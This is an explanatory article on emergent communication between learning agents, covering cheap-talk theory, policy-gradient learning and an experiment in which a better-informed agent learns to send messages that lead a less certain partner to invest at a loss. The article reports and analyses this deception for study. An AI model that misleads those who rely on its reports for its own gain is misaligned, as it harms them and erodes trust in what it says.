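# How better-informed agents learn to deceive less certain ones through a message channel

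## Agents that learn to send messages: the setting and its terms

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how software agents learn to exchange useful messages without being given a language. The agents start with a few arbitrary symbols, play the same game repeatedly, and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. In most of this research, all the agents share one reward, so a message that informs the listener also benefits the speaker. When the agents' rewards differ, messages can also leave the listener worse off.

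In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (2023), Orzan, Acar and colleagues reported a case in which one agent observed the exact return on a joint investment and its partner observed the figure with noise. The better-informed agent learned to send messages that led its partner to invest at a loss. They called this deception, and the journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), reports the same finding and uses the same term. Understanding the result requires some game theory, which covers what messages can achieve between parties whose interests differ, and some reinforcement learning, which covers how a program changes its behaviour after a reward.

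### Sender, receiver and cheap talk

A sender-receiver game has two players. The sender observes a fact, called the state, and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine each player's payoff. In the standard formal version, which Sobel sets out in *Signaling Games* (2007), the receiver also starts with a probability for each state. The sender's strategy is then a rule for choosing a message given the state, and the receiver's strategy is a rule for choosing an action given the message.

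Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a job interview as their example. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks either equally likely and has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one not. An able person would be bored in the undemanding job and do it badly. The payoffs, Sally's first and the employer's second, are:

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
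|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally says nothing, the employer does best by offering the undemanding job, which has an average payoff of 1.5 for the employer, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally's average payoff is then 0.5. If she states her ability truthfully and the employer believes her, her average payoff rises to 1.5 and the employer's to 2. She has no reason to lie, because lying would get her a job she does not want.

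The payoffs in the table don't depend on what Sally says, so her words are cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that affect payoffs only through what the receiver does. Such talk can still matter, because the employer's response to it affects payoffs, and here a mistake by the employer hurts Sally as well. Some economists have concluded that cheap talk must be worthless, which Farrell and Rabin call a verbal confusion.

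Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally earns 2 there instead of 0 and Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in both states. This is called pooling, which means sending the same message in different states, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart. The employer learns nothing from the claim and gives her the undemanding job. This hurts a high-ability Sally too, because a low-ability Sally would make the same claim. Pooling can also be partial, as when a sender sends one message for two states and reports a third honestly. Sobel reserves the term "pooling equilibrium" for complete pooling and describes the mixed cases as partially revealing. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled the range of milder conflicts between Sally's two situations, in which vague messages can still convey some information.

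A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Truthful talk is an equilibrium in the first version of the interview. Another is babbling, in which Sally's words have no connection with her ability and the employer ignores them. Sally gains nothing by choosing her words more carefully, since the employer ignores her, and the employer gains nothing by listening, since her words carry no information. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium.

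Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as a prediction about Sally, because she and the employer both speak English and would start from the ordinary meanings of words. Software agents that use arbitrary symbols have no ordinary meanings to start from, so this argument does not apply to them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, accordingly treats a training run that ends with an unused channel as having converged, but to an unhelpful equilibrium.

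### How a reward changes what an agent does

The definition of an equilibrium does not specify how agents reach one. Learning agents do so, if at all, by trial and error. Each agent adjusts its policy, which gives a probability for each available action in each situation the agent can observe. In a small game, a table can hold all these probabilities. In a larger one, a neural network computes them from the observation, and learning changes the network's internal numbers, called parameters.

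The table version is easier to follow by hand. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes it with urns. In a simple game, there are two equally likely states, A and B, and the receiver has one matching action for each. Both players earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender can send one of two messages, symbol 3 or symbol 7. The sender has an urn for each state, holding balls marked with symbols, and the receiver has an urn for each symbol, holding balls marked with actions. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, so both players choose at random and succeed half the time. The symbols have no meaning yet, because the sender is equally likely to use either one in each state and the receiver's action does not depend on which one it receives.

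Suppose the state is A, the sender draws symbol 3, and the receiver draws action A. Both earn 1. The sender adds a symbol 3 ball to its urn for state A, and the receiver adds an action A ball to its urn for symbol 3. The next time state A comes up, the sender picks symbol 3 with probability two thirds, and the receiver picks action A with probability two thirds if it sees symbol 3.

The lucky match also affects state B, which has not yet occurred. The receiver has begun to answer symbol 3 with action A, so in state B symbol 3 would now succeed only one time in three, while symbol 7 would still succeed one time in two. The sender therefore tends to earn rewards faster with symbol 7 in state B, and comes to use it there. If the first success had paired symbol 7 with state A, the code would probably have been reversed, and it would have worked equally well.

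*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* cites a proof that in the smallest game, with two equally likely states, two messages and two actions, reinforcement learning ends in a working code with probability 1. The proof covers players who share their reward and does not establish a comparable result for players who do not.

A learned message starts with no meaning and acquires one from how the sender and receiver are trained to use it. Freeborn measures the information it carries in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a state's probability given the message to its probability beforehand. At the start the ratio is 1, so the message carries no information. Once symbol 3 appears only in state A, which had a probability of 0.5 beforehand, the ratio is 2 and the message carries one bit. The same calculation works for the receiver's actions in place of the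 states. The two figures agree in a finished code between players with a shared reward, but they are separate quantities, because a message can be a poor guide to the state and still change the receiver's action a good deal.

Neural-network agents do the equivalent of adding balls by a policy-gradient update. The oldest widely used version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a game that lasts one round it is:

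θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to the agent's action a after observation o. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | o) makes that action more likely. G is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and α sets the step size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the rule to supervised training in which the agent's own past actions serve as the correct answers, each weighted by how well it turned out. The rule makes an action more probable if its reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below.

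For example, suppose a single parameter controls the choice between two symbols through an S-shaped logistic curve. The probability of symbol 3 starts at 0.5, the baseline is 0.5 and α is 1. If the agent sends symbol 3 and earns 1, the parameter rises by 0.25 and the probability rises to about 0.56. If it earns 0 instead, the probability falls to about 0.44. Real training uses smaller steps and averages them over many rounds.

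For a sender, a is the message and G is the sender's own payoff. In this plain form, the rule has no term for whether the message matched the state. Accuracy matters only if the receiver's response to an accurate message happens to raise the sender's payoff.

The agents also cannot inspect each other. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that when agents exchange discrete symbols and learn from reward alone, each treats the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that guarantees proved for a single learner in a fixed world do not carry over, because this environment changes as the other agent learns.

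### The public goods game

In Sally's interview only the employer acts. The public goods game gives every player an action, so an agent that sends messages also has a choice of its own to make, and an observer can compare the two. Each of n players holds some coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them all. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. Player i receives

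u_i = (f/n) × (total contributed) + (whatever i kept)

With two players, a coin in the pot returns f/2 to the player who put it there and another f/2 to the partner. The private return is what an agent itself gains or loses by contributing instead of keeping its coins. For 4 coins it is 4 × f/2 − 4, or 2f − 4, and it is the same whatever the partner does. Orzan and colleagues give the payoffs for two players with 4 coins each at four values of f:

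| f | Both contribute | One contributes (contributor, keeper) | Neither contributes | Private return | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | −3 | competitive |
| 1.5 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 4 | −1 | mixed-motive |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 4, 8 | 4, 4 | 0 | boundary |
| 3.5 | 14, 14 | 7, 11 | 4, 4 | +3 | cooperative |

When f is above 2, a contributor gets back more than it put in, and the game is cooperative. When f is between 1 and 2, the pot grows but a contributor gets back less than it put in. Each player does better by keeping its coins, but both would be better off if both contributed (6 each instead of 4). This is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When f is below 1, the pot shrinks, so contributing loses coins for the pair as well as for the contributor. "Competitive" is a slightly strong word for this last case, since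 both players prefer 4 each to 2 each. Their interests conflict when only one contributes, because the player who keeps its coins then gets 5, its best result.

Economists usually study the game with f fixed between 1 and n. Orzan and colleagues also let f fall below 1 or above n, and they draw a new value every round. This makes f the state of the game. Agents that know f can tell which action has the higher payoff, while the others have to guess or ask.

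### Asymmetric uncertainty and what it is not

Asymmetric uncertainty means that some agents know a payoff-relevant fact more precisely than others. In the public goods game, that fact is f. The informed agent observes f exactly, or with less noise than its partner. The uncertain agent observes f with noise or not at all, so it has reason to listen to the informed agent's messages. If both agents observe f with the same amount of noise, their uncertainty is symmetric.

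In Garrido-Merchán's simplest communication example, two players are equally capable but have unequal knowledge. The sender sees whether the state is A or B, the receiver has to match it, and both earn 1 for a match. Guessing earns each of them 0.5 on average, and a channel with two symbols raises that to 1. Because their rewards are identical, a misleading message would lower the sender's reward as much as the receiver's, so unequal knowledge does no harm here.

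Agents can have conflicting interests without being uncertain about the payoffs. Suppose two agents play the public goods game and both know that f is exactly 1.5, and therefore know every payoff. Each earns more by keeping its coins, at the other's expense. A message about f would be pointless because both already know its value.

Asymmetric uncertainty also differs from ignorance of the other's motives. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, separate social uncertainty, about how other agents will behave, from environmental uncertainty, about what the environment will yield. Suppose two people both read f = 3.5 off the same screen and both play only for coins, so their interests agree. Neither knows whether the other plays for coins or to finish ahead, and a more precise reading of f would not help them find out. Someone playing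 to finish ahead would keep the coins, because a lone contributor ends with 7 and the keeper with 11.

Game theory can treat both kinds of ignorance with the same mathematics. In 1967, John Harsanyi showed how to model a player's unknown motives as another hidden variable, the player's "type". The practical remedies still differ, since a better measurement of f cures ignorance about f, while a record of the partner's past conduct helps with ignorance about the partner's motives.

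Unequal ability is the easiest of these to mistake for unequal information, since both lead to bad choices. Suppose two agents both observe f = 3.5 exactly and play for coins, and each knows this about the other. One has trained for a long time and always contributes, while the other has just begun training and contributes half the time. The beginner has the information it needs but hasn't yet learned to use it. In the experiment of Orzan and colleagues, the disadvantaged agent lacks information instead. Both agents are small neural networks with the same learning rule, but one observes f with noise. Retraining with the exact value of f would distinguish the two handicaps, because it would remove only a disadvantage caused by missing information.

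## Why unequal uncertainty gives the better-informed agent an opening

A noisy view of f costs the uncertain agent coins even when nobody misleads it, because it sometimes contributes when it should keep. Messages from the informed agent could fix that. They also let the informed agent influence what its partner does, and the partner can lose by it. The argument has five premises:

1. The receiver's best action depends on the state.
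2. The sender knows the state better than the receiver does.
3. In some states the two players' interests agree about the receiver's action, and in others they conflict.
4. The receiver cannot tell which kind of state it is in.
5. The receiver's response to a message depends on how that response has paid on average, across all the states in which the message arrived.

If these conditions hold, a receiver that learned to trust a message where interests agree will respond to it the same way where they conflict, and the sender can gain by reusing it there. The sender doesn't need to plan this, as long as it gets a higher reward from the reused message than from an honest one.

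### The payoffs in the four games

In their two-player experiment, Orzan and colleagues set f to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Each player has 4 coins, so the private return to contributing is again 2f − 4. A contribution also adds 2f to the partner's payoff, whatever the partner does.

| f | Contributor's private return (2f − 4) | Partner's gain (2f) | Change in the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
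| 1.5 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 2.5 | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| 3.5 | +3 | +7 | +10 |

The partner's gain is positive in every row, so the informed agent earns more when the uncertain agent contributes, whatever f is and whatever the informed agent does with its own coins. The uncertain agent also gains from contributing when f is 2.5 or 3.5, but it loses when f is 0.5 or 1.5.

Suppose the uncertain agent has learned to contribute when it sees symbol 3 and to keep its coins when it sees symbol 7. The sender can use symbol 3 honestly, or extend it to one or both of the games in which contributing is a mistake. With the four games equally likely, the averages are:

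| Sender uses symbol 3 when f is | Receiver's average return per symbol 3 | Receiver's gain per round, compared with always keeping | Sender's income per round from the receiver's coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or 3.5 | +2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 | +1 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| any of the four | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

If the sender also uses symbol 3 when f = 1.5, it gains 3 coins each time and the receiver loses 1. The receiver still gains on average by contributing when it sees symbol 3, because its gains in the cooperative games exceed this loss. If the sender uses symbol 3 when f = 0.5 as well, it gains only 1 coin each time and the receiver loses 3. The receiver then gets the same message in every game, and its returns from contributing (−3, −1, +1 and +3) cancel exactly, so on average it earns the same whether it contributes or keeps its coins. Orzan and colleagues chose the four values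 of f to produce this balance.

That balance holds in coins, but the agents learned from scaled rewards. Orzan and colleagues divided each reward by the largest one the agent could have received in that game, which is 5, 7, 10 or 14 coins. On that scale the private returns are about −0.60, −0.14, +0.10 and +0.21, with an average of −0.11. A receiver that gets the same message in all four games therefore has a slight incentive to keep its coins, while the sender still gains from the receiver's contribution in every game.

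### Objections to the premises

In the textbook two-player game, f stays between 1 and 2, so keeping always pays more and news about f is useless to the receiver. Such news is useful here only because some values of f lie above 2. How often those values occur also matters. Let q be the share of rounds with a cooperative game (f = 2.5 or 3.5), with the two games of each kind equally likely. If the sender uses the same symbol in every game, the receiver's average return from obeying it is 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2. This return is zero at q = 0.5 and −0.4 at q = 0.4, so the sender has to be more honest when cooperative games are rarer if the receiver is to keep obeying.

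The sender's knowledge matters even when it sends symbol 3 in every state. An agent that had never observed f could do the same, but its symbol would have arrived equally often in every state from the start, so the receiver would have had no reason to treat it as good news. An informed sender can first tie symbol 3 to the cooperative games. The sender also uses its knowledge to decide when to keep its own coins.

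A deeper objection is that the players' interests never really agree, because the sender gains from a contribution in every state. Farrell and Rabin call a sender's type self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it is that type exactly when it is. An informed agent wants its partner to believe f is high whether it sees f = 3.5 or f = 0.5, so the high type is not self-signalling. Sally, similarly, wanted the better-paid job even when her ability was low. The players do prefer the same outcome at f = 2.5 and f = 3.5, but this is partly a coincidence. The coincidence is enough for a receiver that learns from its own payoffs, because it registers only that contributing after symbol 3 earned a good payoff. A receiver that thinks about why the sender chose symbol 3 would be harder to persuade.

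The receiver also gets some idea of which kind of game it is in from its own reading of f. How much it learns depends on the noise and requires a separate calculation.

A receiver whose neural network takes both the message and the reading as inputs can learn to obey symbol 3 when the reading is high and ignore it when the reading is low. The receiver then relies on average results over rounds with similar readings, which leaves the sender less room to deceive it, but still some.

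The conclusion also assumes that the sender will take a gain in one state without counting the damage to its credibility in the others. A sender that could commit in advance might well stay honest at f = 0.5, where it gains so little, but in cheap talk it cannot commit. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, formalize this by requiring that the sender use only messages that are best for it in each state, given how the receiver responds. Similarly, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, point out that their sender, a reinforcement-learning program, does not take into account how changing its messages in one state alters its payoffs in others.

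### How noise changes the pull of a message

In the experiment, an uncertain agent's reading is f plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose it reads 1.0 and considered the four games equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each game is then proportional to exp(−(1.0 − f)² / 2σ²). Orzan and colleagues used σ = 2 when only one agent was uncertain and σ = 0.5 when both were:

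| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that f = 0.5 | 49.5% | 30.8% |
| Probability that f = 1.5 | 49.5% | 30.8% |
| Probability that f = 2.5 | 0.9% | 24.0% |
| Probability that f = 3.5 | 0.0003% | 14.5% |
| Expected private return to contributing | −1.97 | −0.55 |

Contributing looks like a loss of about 2.0 coins with the sharper reading (σ = 0.5) and about 0.6 with the noisier one (σ = 2). The two agents differ even more in how easily a message can persuade them. Suppose the sender uses symbol 3 in the cooperative games k times as often as in the other two. Seeing the symbol then multiplies the odds of a cooperative game by k. After a reading of 1.0, contributing is profitable only if k exceeds about 1.8 when σ is 2, or about 218 when σ is 0.5. A slightly informative symbol can therefore persuade the less certain agent to contribute, while the more certain agent would need an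 almost perfectly reliable one.

Without messages, an agent should contribute when its reading is above 2, the midpoint of the four values of f. With σ = 2, it would contribute in about 23%, 40%, 60% and 77% of rounds as f rises from 0.5 to 3.5, which is close to what the trained agents did when they had no channel. It would earn about 0.46 coins a round more than by always keeping, compared with 0.92 more if σ = 0.5. An agent that knew f exactly would earn 1.00 more. Averaged over all readings, honest messages are therefore worth 0.54 coins a round to the agent with σ = 2 and 0.08 to the agent with σ = 0.5.

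These figures also show how much dishonesty a receiver should tolerate. If the sender reuses symbol 3 only at f = 1.5, a receiver that always obeys the symbol earns 0.75 coins a round, compared with 0.46 from its own noisy reading, even though the message costs it a coin every time f is 1.5. If the sender uses the symbol in all four games, obeying it earns nothing, and the receiver would do better to ignore it. An agent with σ = 0.5 should ignore the sender in both cases, since its own reading earns 0.92.

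### What a receiver that considers motives would do

The main objection to this argument comes from game theory. A receiver that knows the payoffs can work out that the sender gains from a contribution in every state, so it should ignore any message that encourages one.

The standard solution for games of this kind is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In each state, the sender must use only messages that are at least as good for it as any other message in use. The receiver, knowing the sender's strategy, must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose its best action given those beliefs. If symbol 3 made a contribution more likely than symbol 7 did, the sender would send symbol 3 in every state, and the symbol would carry no information. So in equilibrium, all messages in use must make a contribution equally likely. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a sender that always wants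 the same one of two actions as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

The channel still has no effect in equilibrium when the receiver gets a noisy reading. Whatever message arrives, a higher reading makes contributing look better, so the receiver contributes above some cut-off reading and keeps its coins below it. The sender gains from a lower cut-off in every state, so it always uses the message with the lowest one. In equilibrium, all messages in use therefore have the same cut-off, which is 2, and the receiver acts exactly as it would with no channel.

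The messages need not be strictly uninformative, at least when the receiver has no reading of its own. The sender could use one symbol for f = 0.5 and 3.5 and another for 1.5 and 2.5, which would give the receiver one bit of information about f. But the private returns average zero in both groups, so the receiver could do nothing useful with that bit.

Equilibrium theory therefore predicts babbling without deception in these four games. The sender may send the same encouraging symbol in every game, but the receiver knows this and isn't fooled. This is a sound objection to the fifth premise if the receiver knows the sender's payoffs and strategy and reasons from them. The agents in the experiment had no such knowledge. They adjusted their behaviour to rewards, and the uncertain ones contributed at low f far more often with the channel than without it. Even so, an agent with σ = 2 earns about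 0.46 coins a round less by obeying a symbol that arrives in every game than by trusting its own reading, so it has a reward-based reason to stop listening. Farrell and Rabin do not think the theory describes people exactly, remarking that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

### When interests differ only by degree

The babbling result depends on a sender that wants the same action in every state. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a milder case, in which an adviser wants a somewhat higher number than the listener would choose.

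In the version most often used as an example, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the receiver's action is a number a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants a to equal θ + b. Both players know the bias b, which is positive.

The sender cannot credibly report the exact state. Suppose the sender's bias is b = 0.1 and the true state is θ = 0.5. If the receiver believed whatever it heard, the sender would report 0.6. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the sender would report 0.7, and so on. Communication is still possible because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver recognises only "low" and "high", a sender with a modest bias may report truthfully because saying "high" when the state is low would exaggerate too much.

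To see where the dividing lines fall, split the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals with one message for each. Call the ends of the intervals t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. The receiver's best response to a message is the midpoint of its interval. A sender whose state lies exactly on a dividing line must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of the line would switch. Its preferred number, tₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky's lecture simplifies this to

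tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it, so messages about high states, the direction in which the sender exaggerates, are vaguer. Starting from t₀ = 0, the rule gives tₙ = n·t₁ + 2n(n − 1)b. The last point has to be 1 and the first interval has to have positive length, which is possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the players can sustain at most two. The cut is at t₁ = (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The receiver answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. A sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from both answers. A sender at 0.2 would like 0.3 and does better with "low", which gets an answer 0.15 away, than with "high", which gets one 0.35 away.

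Even two vague messages cut the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so it falls by the same amount. A smaller bias allows more and finer messages, up to three at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, only babbling is possible. Crawford and Sobel proved that such interval equilibria exist for a wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

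When the true value is 0.35, the sender says "high" and the receiver answers 0.65, which is well above the truth. But the receiver knows that "high" covers every value from 0.3 upwards, so its answer is right on average and the pooling doesn't deceive it. No similar compromise is possible in the four public goods games, because the receiver has only two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state.

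The model also gives reason to doubt that a more accurate private signal protects the receiver. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) studies how the sender's messages change when the receiver has a noisy signal of its own. In the opening example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number ⅓ above the true state. Without a private signal, in the most informative equilibrium the sender reveals state 0 and uses one message for the other two states. If the sender lied in state 0, the receiver would choose ¾, which is further from the sender's preferred ⅓ than the truthful answer of 0.

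Then the receiver gets a signal that is correct 70% of the time. If the sender lies in state 0, the receiver will probably also have a low signal and will answer only ½. That is closer to the one third the sender wants than the 0 it would get by telling the truth. The sender therefore gains by lying, so the receiver can no longer believe the message. The receiver's average squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.071, even though it has gained a signal. More generally, Moreno de Barreda proves that for any bias, a sufficiently precise private signal ends all communication.

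When the uncertain agent gets a more accurate reading of f, it can lose the better-informed agent's honest advice, but only if it was getting any. In the four public goods games, players who reason about each other's motives gave no honest advice, so a more accurate reading clearly benefits the uncertain agent.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

All these senders care only about their own payoffs. If the sender instead cared about both players' payoffs equally, the problem would largely disappear in the two-player game. Such a sender wants a contribution whenever f is above 1, because that increases the pair's total, so it uses symbol 3 at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 but not at 0.5. The receiver's average return from obeying is +1, so it obeys even if it cares only about its own coins, although it still loses a coin at f = 1.5 while the pair as a whole gains.

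With a third player and the same four values of f, a contributor gets back only a third of the multiplied coins, and the private returns fall to about −3.33, −2, −0.67 and +0.67. The well-meaning sender still wants contributions whenever f is above 1. But a self-interested receiver would now lose 0.67 coins on average by obeying symbol 3, so it keeps its coins whatever the sender says. The sender can't make the symbol credible by reserving it for f = 3.5, because the receiver can work out that the sender would also want to use it at 1.5 and 2.5.

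Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, prove a general result of this kind, with climate change as their main application. In their model, n people each choose how much to do of an activity that benefits them but adds to a common damage. An expert knows the severity of the damage, ω, and wants to maximize total welfare. Each person counts only the harm to themselves, φ(ω), which rises with ω, while the expert counts the harm to everyone, nφ(ω). Even if everyone knew ω, they would do more of the activity than the expert wants, so the expert has a reason to exaggerate the damage.

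Under mild technical conditions, Colo and Pommey show that no informative communication is possible if

E[φ(ω)] ≤ n · φ(a)

Here a is the mildest possible severity, and E[φ(ω)] is the harm that each person, before hearing anything, expects to suffer. The condition means that even in the mildest case, the harm to the whole group is at least as large as the harm each person already expects for themselves. The expert then wants people to be more pessimistic in every state, so no warning is credible.

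Suppose φ(ω) = ω and the severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The expected harm is 1.5, and the right side of the condition is already 2 with two people, so communication fails. If the severity could be anywhere between 1 and 50, the expected harm would be 25.5, and the condition would guarantee failure only with 26 or more people. There is therefore more room for credible advice when uncertainty is wide and the group is small.

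Information can still be valuable when the expert cannot share it credibly. In one of Colo and Pommey's numerical cases, the expert is credible with two people but not with four, even though informing the four would raise total welfare if the expert could commit to a disclosure rule. When some people are more exposed to the damage than others, an expert who sides with the most exposed can be credible in cases where one who weighs everyone equally cannot. Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts tell the truth, and that their audience ignores them because of the gap between private and total harm. The result applies to claims the audience cannot check, and Colo and Pommey allow that a scientific reputation may restore some credibility.

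## The public goods experiment in which the deception was found

In the four public goods games, players who reason about each other's motives should gain nothing from a message channel. Orzan and colleagues trained agents that do not reason this way, and the channel changed their behaviour a great deal. Two papers report the experiment. The 2023 workshop paper gives the contribution rates of every type of agent in every game. *Learning in public goods games*, published in the workshop's special issue in 2025, repeats the central figures and adds a second learning algorithm and significance tests. It omits the earlier claim that the deception occurs with three players.

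### One round of training

At the start of each round, the program draws one of the four values of the multiplication factor f. The informed agent sees it exactly, and the uncertain agent sees it with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. When σ is 2 and f is 0.5, about 40% of the noisy readings are negative, even though f cannot be. In a later study of reputation in the same game, Orzan and colleagues set negative readings to zero.

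An agent that can send messages has two separate neural networks. The message network turns the reading into a probability for each of a fixed set of symbols, and the program draws one symbol from those probabilities. The action network takes the reading and the messages sent in that round, and returns a probability of contributing. Both agents act at the same moment, and the round ends when they collect their payoffs. Neither keeps a record of what the other sent, so if following a symbol costs the uncertain agent three coins, the only trace is a small change in its network's parameters.

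After each batch of rounds, the program updates the networks with REINFORCE, using the batch's average reward as the baseline. Each agent's message network and action network both learn from that agent's own payoff. In the workshop version, training lasts 500 epochs. The contribution rates are averages over 80 separate training runs.

According to the workshop paper, these four values of f were chosen so that contributing and keeping would earn equal rewards on average. Scaling the rewards by each game's maximum makes keeping slightly better on average. In the journal version, the criterion is instead that agents that see f exactly should settle on the better action in each game.

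### The two biases added to the learning rule

Agents that start with meaningless symbols can easily end up ignoring them. To make the agents more likely to use the channel, both versions add a term to each network's loss, the number that training reduces. Each added term lowers the loss when the agent behaves in the desired way.

The signalling bias applies to the message network:

L_ps = −E[ λ · H(π̄_C) − (H(π_C | o) − H_target)² ]

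H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 bits when one symbol is certain and 1 bit when two symbols are equally likely. π̄_C is how often the sender uses each symbol, averaged over the batch, π_C | o is how often it uses each symbol after a particular reading o, and λ is a weight. The loss is low when the sender uses all its symbols about equally often overall, but the entropy of its choice after any one reading is close to the target. The journal version sets that target to half the logarithm of the number of actions, which is half a bit for two actions. With two symbols, a sender would hit the target by using one of them 89% of the time after a given reading. The term therefore favours a sender whose symbols vary with its readings. It does not depend on which symbol goes with which reading, or on whether the symbols help anyone.

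The listening bias applies to the action network:

L_pl = −Σₐ | π_A(a | o, m) − π_A(a | o, 0) |

This compares the agent's action probabilities after message m with its probabilities when a blank replaces the message. Suppose an agent would contribute with probability 0.3 after a blank and 0.9 after symbol 3. The two probabilities of contributing differ by 0.6 and so do the two probabilities of keeping, so L_pl is −1.2. A change in the opposite direction, from 0.9 to 0.3, would earn the same bonus. The action network's full loss is then

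−(G − b) · log π_A(a | o, m) + λ_A · L_pl

where λ_A sets the weight of the bias. (The journal prints the first part without its minus sign, which a loss needs.) The blank serves only as a reference point. An agent can therefore earn the bonus by responding in the same way to every real symbol, as long as it would have acted differently on a blank. Whether this term produced the misleading messages is a separate question, but it was part of the training in every condition with a channel.

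### What the agents did with two players

The workshop paper's results for two players are below. Each cell gives the contribution rate without the channel, then with it. Where both agents have the same noise level, the rate is their average.

| f | Both informed | One uncertain (σ = 2): informed agent | One uncertain (σ = 2): uncertain agent | One uncertain, noise modelled: informed agent | One uncertain, noise modelled: uncertain agent | Both uncertain (σ = 0.5) | Both uncertain, noise modelled |
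|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.47 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.20 → 0.54 | 0.16 → 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.99 |

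Orzan and colleagues describe the case with one uncertain agent as deception. Without a channel, the informed agent plays every game almost perfectly. The uncertain agent contributes more often as f rises, but it often contributes when it should not and fails to contribute when it should. When the informed agent has a one-way channel to its partner, the uncertain agent contributes in at least 95% of rounds whatever f is. *Learning in public goods games* gives the same eight figures for this agent.

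Contributing is the right choice when f is 2.5 or 3.5, so the channel helps the uncertain agent by overcoming its harmful hesitation. It is the wrong choice when f is 0.5 or 1.5, and the informed agent itself contributes only 9% and 17% of the time in those games. Without the channel, the uncertain agent relied on its own reading, and its contribution rate rose from 17% in the worst game to 80% in the best. With the channel open, that reading makes almost no difference to whether it contributes.

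An average rate of 0.95 could mean that the agent contributed 95% of the time in every run, or that it always contributed in most runs and seldom in a few. The workshop paper also does not tabulate which symbols the informed agent sent in which game, so readers have to infer the agent's signalling code from the contribution rates.

### Who gained

The table is enough to work out what the channel did to each agent's income, because the payoffs are linear. An agent's average payoff at a given f is

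4 + (2f − 4) × (its own contribution rate) + 2f × (its partner's contribution rate)

and this holds however the two agents' choices are correlated. The following figures are a calculation from the workshop table, in coins per round, for the case where one agent is uncertain and does not model the noise.

| f | Informed agent | Uncertain agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.51 | −2.25 | −1.74 |
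| 1.5 | +1.64 | −0.12 | +1.52 |
| 2.5 | +1.69 | −0.19 | +1.50 |
| 3.5 | +0.89 | −0.19 | +0.70 |
| Average | +1.18 | −0.69 | +0.50 |

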